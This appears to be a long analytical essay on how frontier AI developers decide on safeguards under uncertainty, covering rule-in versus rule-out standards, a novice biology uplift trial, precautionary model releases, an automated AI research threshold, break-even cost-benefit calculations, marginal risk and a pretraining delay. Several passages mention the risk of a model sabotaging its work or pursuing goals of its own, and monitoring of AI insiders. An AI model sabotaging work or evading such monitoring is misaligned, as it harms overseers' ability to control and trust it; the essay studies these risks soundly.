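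*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from copies of its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned the novices to work with help from AI models or with the internet alone. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

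Four participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (p = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% in the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI help raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

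Too few people completed the workflow, four in one group and five in the other, to conclude that AI gave no help. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate, calculated from those counts, runs from about 10 percentage points lower to about 7 points higher. Adding 7 points to the base rate of 6.6% would slightly more than double it, so the result is compatible with AI doubling the number of novices who finish, and also with AI reducing it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that base would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

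A trial can give evidence of safety only if its designers decide beforehand how much uplift they could tolerate and then show that the whole interval lies below that figure. Drug researchers use this method to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. If the statistical model is sound, the pooled estimate makes a tripling of success on a typical task unlikely, but it does not exclude a doubling.

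The trial is still the best available reason to distrust exam scores alone. It gives a developer good grounds to say that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it provides much less reassurance about late-2026 models.

### Rule-in and rule-out standards

When test results neither show nor exclude danger, a developer's decision depends on where it places the burden of proof. A rule-in standard requires safeguards only once evidence shows that the model has crossed a threshold, while a rule-out standard requires them unless evidence shows that it has not.

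Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success and uses a 95% interval. A rule-in standard requires safeguards only if the whole interval is above 2, while a rule-out standard requires them unless the whole interval is below 2. The pooled interval from the laboratory trial runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the company would have to add safeguards under the rule-out standard but not under the rule-in standard. If a larger trial narrowed the interval to between 1.1 and 1.8, both standards would let the company go ahead without safeguards.

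Companies rarely give a number for uplift, and they don't say how sure they need to be before they count a danger as shown or excluded. Their wording still suggests different standards. Amazon's framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, has the development team apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, which is close to a rule-in standard. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes its biological threshold as the point when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" a threat, which is easier to meet on incomplete evidence.

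A rule-in standard tends to let dangerous models through, especially when the tests are weak. It also rewards weak testing. A company that runs a trial with twenty people will almost never get a statistically significant result, so the standard will almost never require it to add safeguards. A company might run a trial this small without meaning to avoid safeguards, simply because it is short of time before a launch.

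A rule-out standard tends to burden harmless models. Its great advantage, which Sachs also saw in the strong precautionary principle, is that it gives the company a reason to pay for good tests. But once tests have saturated, even a diligent company can't produce the evidence that would exempt a model from safeguards, so it will have to put them on every new model, dangerous or not. After a few such releases, people can no longer learn much about a particular model from a finding that a threshold "cannot be ruled out".

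Taken literally, a rule-out standard would also apply to a model that nobody has any positive reason to worry about. EU courts do not accept that sort of hypothetical risk as a basis for precaution. A more defensible version would require safeguards when there is some real evidence of a dangerous capability and the developer can't rule it out. Two companies did roughly this in 2025.

### Two precautionary releases in 2025

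Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which combined tighter security against theft of the model's weights with safeguards against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not required this standard for any earlier model.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the result without AI. Even with the margins of 11 to 13 points that Anthropic gave for each figure, Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans. But nobody in the trial had to carry out a plan, so the results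 don't show whether Opus 4 would help someone acquire a weapon.

The company announced that it needed more detailed study to determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It called the new protections "precautionary and provisional". It also adopted the standard early to simplify later releases and to give itself time to improve the safeguards in use.

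Anthropic did exclude the danger for Sonnet 4, and released it under the lower standard. In the planning trial, the ranges for the two models overlap slightly, at 31% to 53% for Sonnet 4 and 50% to 76% for Opus 4. The trial alone would be weak grounds for treating them differently. Anthropic had other tests, but the example shows that the standard a model is released under can depend on where a company draws the line between "unlikely" and "ruled out".

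OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Earlier in 2025, the company had described its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, reports that OpenAI decided to treat the new system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. The company's tests included written biology questions and the troubleshooting of laboratory procedures.

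If OpenAI rates a system High under its framework, the system needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. OpenAI added monitors that check whether a conversation concerns biology and then examine suspicious conversations more closely. Neither company held its model back. Both aimed the new protections at a narrow range of subjects, so they could act on weak evidence without taking much away from most users.

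The laboratory trial later gave some support to sceptics, since novices with AI models from the same period did not finish significantly more often. But the companies were not necessarily wrong to add safeguards, because they had to decide before those results existed, and the results would not have excluded the danger anyway. By September 2026 Anthropic no longer merely suspected danger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

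The same document also records a less cautious decision. A model crosses Anthropic's next threshold if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapons project. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. In 2025, the company had treated uncertainty about a threshold as a reason to move up to a stronger standard, but in 2026 it accepted some uncertainty about a higher threshold without moving up. It may have had better grounds for confidence the second time, but a framework that only distinguishes "crossed" from "not crossed" does not show how much doubt the company will tolerate.

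### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Biology tests can at least be calibrated against laboratories and experts. Companies have had even more trouble with thresholds for automated AI research, the ability of models to do the work of the people who build them. If models could do that work, AI capabilities might grow faster than anyone could test or secure them.

Anthropic's policy at the start of 2026 set a threshold at which a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments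 alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had already promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

The subjective part included a survey of 16 of the company's staff. In May METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had looked mainly at full automation, when AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports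 that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

By then Anthropic had rewritten its policy. The new threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of improvement in AI capabilities doubles, provided that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. In April the company clarified that the doubling refers to overall progress in capabilities, not to its researchers' productivity. Anthropic calls this an early-warning threshold and intends it to be reached before the danger becomes high.

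Under the second path, the company doesn't have to say exactly what one model can do, but it needs a measure of progress and a baseline, and neither is obvious. For example, if AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, the baseline will be too high and the calculated acceleration too small.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in August that it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems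 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "about 2" would have been more informative to readers than "less than 2". Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

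METR published a broader study on the same day. Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the study's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Like the interval from the biology trial, this one includes values above and below 2. A company applying a rule-in standard could therefore say that nobody had shown a doubling, while one applying a rule-out standard would have to treat the threshold as crossed.

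Experts who read the study disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

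*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

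One day earlier, the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are consistent because the policy lets the company meet the threshold by either observing a doubling or expecting one, so it can do so while no existing model does. METR (2026), using evidence it had gathered by 23 September, similarly thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it found the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers.

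There is a good argument for acting on expectations. By the time a benchmark trend shows that the pace of progress has doubled, the company has already done the faster research and trained the resulting models, so a warning based on an observed doubling would come late. This precaution is about timing, and it rests on more than conjecture because the measured acceleration was already close to the threshold.

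But forecasts are also easy to get wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company could as easily err in the other direction and impose burdens because of an acceleration that never comes. Others would usually check the forecast, but they can't here because the filing, as Zinner notes, does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. A court reviewing a public authority would want at least those details.

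The finding had few visible consequences at first. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this stage includes plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to watch for security threats from human and AI insiders.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses critical capability levels, each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. The company also runs early-warning evaluations with a lower alert threshold, set so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches the critical level. An alert therefore does not establish that the model has reached that level.

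When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it did not find that the model had reached the critical level. It treated the alert as a reason to evaluate the model further and to apply precautionary mitigations in the meantime. On similar evidence, OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High while conceding that the model might not be High. Google's method lets a company admit that it is worried without stretching the definition of its threshold, and the public can tell an alert from a finding that the model has reached the critical level.

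The drawback is that a company can leave a model between the alert and critical levels for a long time, and the framework gives outsiders little means to object if the further evaluation is slow or inconclusive. By contrast, Anthropic applied the full ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 from the day of release.

An alert threshold also works only if the company knows how far below the critical level to set it. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin large enough to cover a model trained with six times as much effective computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly. If capabilities jump, as they may when AI speeds up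 research, a model could pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between two rounds of tests.

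## Setting the acceptable risk and calculating what a delay is worth

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability in its model still has to decide how much to give up for safety. It could set a limit on risk and accept whatever losses are needed to stay below it, which is closer to precaution. Or it could compare the losses from each restriction with the harm it is likely to prevent, which is closer to proportionality. The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same model.

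### Limits on risk in other industries

Many industries express acceptable risk as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur with a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

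For risks between two such limits, operators in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This rule favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison does, because operators must still adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth. Critics find the rule vague and think it stifles innovation.

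The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks don't account for how many people would try to misuse a model or how well society could defend itself. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues knew of no AI company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They recommend that companies set this limit before estimating a model's risk, because a company that has already seen the estimate has strong reasons to call it acceptable. But they would use the limit mainly to decide where to put capability thresholds, because risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

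### The break-even probability

The comparison of costs and benefits starts from the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, given the test results. Call this probability p. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe if the model has the capability and the company releases it without restrictions, and let L be the loss that a catastrophe would cause. The expected loss from release, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is then p × q × L. A restriction that costs C and removes a share r of the risk is worth its cost if

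p × q × L × r > C

Dividing both sides by q × L × r gives the break-even probability, above which a restriction prevents more expected harm than it costs:

p* = C / (q × L × r)

In an invented example, a company could delay its model until it has better safeguards, at a cost of $200 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. If the model has the dangerous capability, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe with $100 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. The delay would remove 80% of that risk, so it would prevent $800 million of expected damage if the model has the capability. The delay is therefore worth its cost if the probability that the model has the capability is above 25%, which is $200 million divided by $800 million.

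The company's tests support any probability from 5% to 50%, with a best estimate of 20%. At 50%, the delay would prevent $400 million of expected loss, twice its cost. At 20%, it would prevent $160 million, less than its cost, so the company should release the model. A precautionary adviser who uses the worst case will therefore disagree with one who uses the best estimate, even though both accept the same evidence and figures.

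The two advisers should agree once they consider a cheaper option. Suppose a misuse classifier would cost $20 million and remove 60% of the risk. It would break even at a probability of about 3%, which is below the whole range that the tests support, so both should want it. Delaying the model instead would remove only another 20% of the original risk and cost another $180 million. Even at a probability of 50%, that extra reduction would prevent only $100 million of expected loss. The delay would be worth the additional cost only if the probability were above 90%.

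The table adds the cost of each option to the expected loss that remains.

| Option (invented figures, $ million) | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without restrictions | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Release with a classifier | 40 | 100 | 220 |
| Delay | 210 | 240 | 300 |

A company that compared the delay only with unrestricted release would have thought the worst case justified the delay. EU judges guard against this mistake by asking whether a milder measure would be enough.

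The answer depends on the classifier working as well as the company thinks. If it removed only 20% of the risk, the break-even probability for delaying instead would fall from 90% to 30%, and the two advisers would disagree again. For an open-weight model, whose users can run it without the classifier, the figure would be close to the original 25%.

The value of r for a delay also needs justification. A company that holds a model back for six months and then releases it unchanged has mostly postponed the harm. The delay can remove 80% of the risk only if the company or someone else uses the time to build better protection.

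The break-even probability also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion in damages, it might ignore the other $90 billion. Its break-even probability for the delay would then be 250%, which no evidence could reach, so it would never delay. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and this gap between private and public losses is a good reason to agree.

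An absolute limit on risk can require a company to spend more than the break-even calculation justifies. Suppose a regulator allows a probability of catastrophe of at most 1 in 1,000 and requires the company to meet that limit even if the worst case of 50% is true. The residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would be 2 in 1,000 with the classifier and exactly 1 in 1,000 with the delay. The company would therefore have to delay and spend $180 million to prevent $100 million of expected loss.

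### Best estimates and worst cases

An adviser who goes by expected value picks the option with the lowest expected loss, based on the best estimate. The usual alternative for cautious people is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Taken literally, maximin ignores probabilities, and in this example it strangely favours releasing the model with no protection. Neither the delay nor the classifier removes all the risk, so the worst outcome of delaying is a catastrophe plus the $200 million already spent, which is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone.

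In a more sensible version, the company calculates the expected cost of each option at the least favourable probability that the evidence supports, here 50%, and picks the option with the lowest cost. That option is the classifier, at $220 million.

This version makes sense when the best estimate is little more than a guess and the harm would be irreversible. But the decision then depends entirely on the top of the range, which poor tests push up. Like a rule-out standard, this version therefore rewards good testing but is harsh when nobody knows how to run a better test.

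The effects of worst-case assumptions also multiply. If the company assumes that q is 5% instead of 1%, the break-even probability for the delay falls from 25% to 5%, and the delay is justified across almost the whole range. The European Commission warned of this kind of exaggeration in its guidelines on precaution. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss gets a break-even probability of zero. Any suspicion would then justify any restriction with a finite cost, even if the risk were of the hypothetical kind that EU courts refuse to accept.

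Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that strong forms of precaution have this flaw because they rule out trading some values against others. Strong forms of the "innovation principle", which industry groups have promoted as a counterweight, have the same flaw. The weak forms of both principles only require people to count all the costs, so a regulator can follow both at once.

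### The costs of two opposite errors

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, starts from the two mistakes a regulator can make: stopping a harmless innovation or allowing a harmful one. The model comes from signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding how strong a signal must be before one acts on it. Applied to a capability test, a developer should restrict the model if the result is sufficiently more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. The ratio it needs is

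((1 − p) / p) × (cost of wrongly restricting / cost of wrongly releasing)

Here p is the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and the loss from each error is how much worse its outcome is than the outcome of the right decision would have been.

Suppose the best estimate of 20% in the invented example comes from earlier evidence, and the company is about to run one more test. Delaying a harmless model wastes $200 million. Releasing a dangerous one without restrictions has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is $600 million more than the $400 million cost of delaying it. The required ratio is therefore 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3, so a result that is a third more likely from a dangerous model than from a harmless one would be enough to justify the delay. Such a result raises the estimate from 20% to 25%, which is the break-even probability already calculated.

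The required ratio for the classifier is about 0.14, so the company should add it unless the test result is at least seven times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If the company could add the classifier but is considering a delay instead, the required ratio is 36, so it would need very strong evidence of danger to justify the delay.

The cheap safeguard therefore calls for something like a rule-out standard, and the expensive one for something like a rule-in standard. A safety framework that sets the same burden of proof for every safeguard will probably be too lax about the cheap ones or too strict about the expensive ones.

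Kaivanto also shows that if one error is much worse than the other, the test hardly matters, and the regulator should immediately either intervene or let the product through. If the difference is smaller, the regulator should wait and monitor. The worse the test is at telling dangerous products from harmless ones, the narrower the range of cases in which the regulator should wait. With a saturated capability test, then, the decision depends almost entirely on how bad people think each error would be. Kaivanto expects this to polarise the debate, because people who distrust the science will call for immediate intervention or immediate release, depending on which error they think is worse.

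### What waiting for better evidence is worth

A company may also be able to hold the model back briefly while it runs a better test. Economists have studied this kind of choice since at least 1974, when Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness. As Kaivanto explains, a decision to preserve the land can be changed later, but development is irreversible. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, developing it now has a further disadvantage, because they lose the chance to use that knowledge.

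Suppose a trial would settle whether the model in the invented example has the capability, and consider first the case with no classifier. Without the trial, the company's best choice is to release the model, at an expected cost of $200 million. With the trial, it would delay only if the model turned out to be dangerous. There is a 20% chance of that, and it would cost $400 million, including the remaining risk, so the expected cost is $80 million. The trial is therefore worth up to $120 million. If holding the model back for the trial costs $40 million, the company should wait, even though the best estimate did not justify the full delay.

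The classifier also changes this answer, because it lowers the expected cost without a trial to $100 million. The trial is then worth only $20 million, so the company should not wait for it. The company can release the model with the classifier, run the trial at the same time, and change the safeguards if the result is bad. A developer of an open-weight model cannot make such changes after release, so waiting keeps its full value.

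These figures are upper limits because no real trial settles the question completely. A trial is worth nothing for this decision if the company would do the same thing whatever the result.

### When nobody can estimate the loss

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that q and L are unknown. Koessler and colleagues say the risks of AI are extremely hard to estimate, and worry that risk thresholds would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups would fight over every number in the model, and doubts that anyone could list the costs for general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses are open-ended.

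The objection is weaker for some decisions than for others. The formula depends only on the product of q and L, which is the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model. In the example, this loss is $1 billion. At the best estimate of 20%, the classifier is worth its cost as long as the expected loss is above $167 million, so the company could have overestimated the loss almost sixfold and still be right to add the classifier. Delaying the model instead becomes worthwhile only if the expected loss is above $4.5 billion. The company therefore only needs to know whether the expected loss is below $167 million, above $4.5 billion, or in between.

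Reasonable people could easily disagree about the delay, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for novel weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A pandemic of that kind would cost trillions of dollars, not $100 billion. With a loss of $1 trillion and q still at 1%, the product is $10 billion, and the delay is better than the classifier even at the best estimate. Someone who thinks q is 0.1% would get the original answer, and no experiment is likely to settle which value of q is right.

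A company that refuses to put numbers on these things still judges them implicitly. If it has no classifier, puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 20% and turns down the $200 million delay, its decision makes sense only if the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model is below $1.25 billion. Outsiders can challenge that figure more easily than a statement that the company considered the risk acceptable. But the company can also cheat by adjusting its estimates. Changing q from 1% to 0.1% would raise the break-even probability for the delay from 25% to 250%, and few readers could show that the new number was wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore have a good case for letting risk estimates inform decisions without determining them.

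### Marginal risk

So far the example has assumed that the company has no competitors. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, some attackers will use that one, so the company's restrictions prevent less harm.

Competitors' models can lower r, the effect of the delay in the formula. If they halve it from 0.8 to 0.4, the delay's break-even probability doubles from 25% to 50%, and the delay only just breaks even in the worst case. The classifier's break-even probability rises from about 3% to about 7%, so the classifier still passes at the best estimate but no longer at the bottom of the range.

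This is a reasonable correction, since there is little point in withholding what anyone can get elsewhere. But each new model becomes part of what is already available, so a series of releases could greatly increase the danger even if each adds only a little. Companies can prevent this by comparing each new model with what was available at a fixed date. OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023.

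Marginal reasoning can also lead several companies to a result that none of them wants. Suppose the $1 billion of expected loss now comes from two companies with equally capable models, again with a 20% probability that the dangerous capability exists. If only one company adds a classifier, most attackers switch to the other model and the risk falls by only 5%. The classifier would cost $20 million and prevent $10 million of expected loss, so neither company would add one alone. If both added one, they would together spend $40 million and prevent $120 million of expected loss.

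Once one company has a classifier, adding one at the second company prevents $110 million in harm and costs $20 million. Each company would therefore be right to add a classifier if it could be sure the other would too. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and Anthropic cited it as a reason for rewriting its safety framework in 2026.

### Anthropic's move from absolute limits to risks and benefits

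Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in October 2024, kept an earlier commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The aim was to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. This rule was precautionary because Anthropic could not use high costs or a careless competitor as an excuse for missing the limit.

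Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For novel biological or chemical weapons, for example, it recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get past, and probably security strong enough to keep such a team from stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on them.

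In place of the absolute limit, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must contain a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and why. This is closer to proportionality, but Anthropic does not have to give a probability, a loss or a maximum acceptable risk. It can also count benefits that are very hard to check. When it relies on marginal risk, these include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

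Anthropic added checks on the marginal-risk argument. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and defends its own decision partly by arguing that other models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

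Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a risk report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors, must also approve the report. This is a sensible safeguard, because marginal risk is the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting. Its weak point is that the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret and apply the policy, so one of the two people who normally approve a report would apparently also decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role" and the extra approval is needed.

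The later versions kept this approach and changed some of the checks. Version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic may pause even when none of its specific commitments require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires the company to disclose when it has redacted something from a public report. It also guarantees that at least 200 employees can read the unredacted reports, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance were guaranteed access.

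Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as strong. These promises fit the example of the two classifiers, in which each company should act once it is sure of the other. But neither promise requires a delay in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some have poor safeguards.

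### Whether the collective-action argument excuses a race

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the firms they turned down, and those firms usually become more interested in the practice. He considers a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might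 get ahead, the benefits of AI are great and he believes companies can build it safely.

Roger Dearnaley gave rough numbers for this reasoning in a comment under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only about 60% when anyone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet.

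Critics answer that Anthropic is helping to create the race it uses as an excuse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He also considers its safety standards far too low to justify this. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still influence others, though less strongly.

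This criticism exposes a weakness in using marginal risk. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But if competitors copy its good practices, as Amodei believes, they probably also respond to its speed. Some of the risk from their models is then avoidable, and a delay by Anthropic would remove more risk than a calculation that treats competitors' behavior as fixed would show. Competitors might instead use the delay to catch up, which would lower r further. Without evidence, Anthropic can't assume that competitors copy its safeguards but ignore its pace.

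The collective-action argument is therefore a sound reason for regulation or for agreements between companies. It is a much weaker reason for one company to release a model, because its strength there depends on how competitors would react, which companies have rarely tested.

### The delay of pretraining from November to January

Anthropic ran a small test of this kind in late 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes from the essay, the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Alignment here means how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. The security work was mainly to protect the model's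 weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

Some coverage confused training with release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the decision as one about a release, although it also reported that Anthropic had pushed back training. Anthropic had separately paused general releases of new frontier models. The difference between delaying training and delaying release matters because a company that delays training has no finished model to test, so it cannot estimate p from test results. It has to act on what it expects of the next model and what it knows about its own safeguards.

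The delay shows that a leading company can take a costly precaution without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move more staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. But one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost, especially since the same essay contained other announcements.

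It is less clear how much the delay slowed the company. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect, based on a model by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. The model suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate does not count the benefit of better security and alignment, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If those improvements are large, the delay could be worth a great deal even if the next model arrives almost on time.

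Outsiders cannot easily check either benefit. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress, but Anthropic did not publish the standard it wants to reach by January, so nobody else can tell what would satisfy him. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

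The delay is also an imperfect test of what happens when one developer slows down alone. Dearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount in the autumn because of its own safety problems, so the six-week delay may have weakened Anthropic's competitive position less than it otherwise would have.

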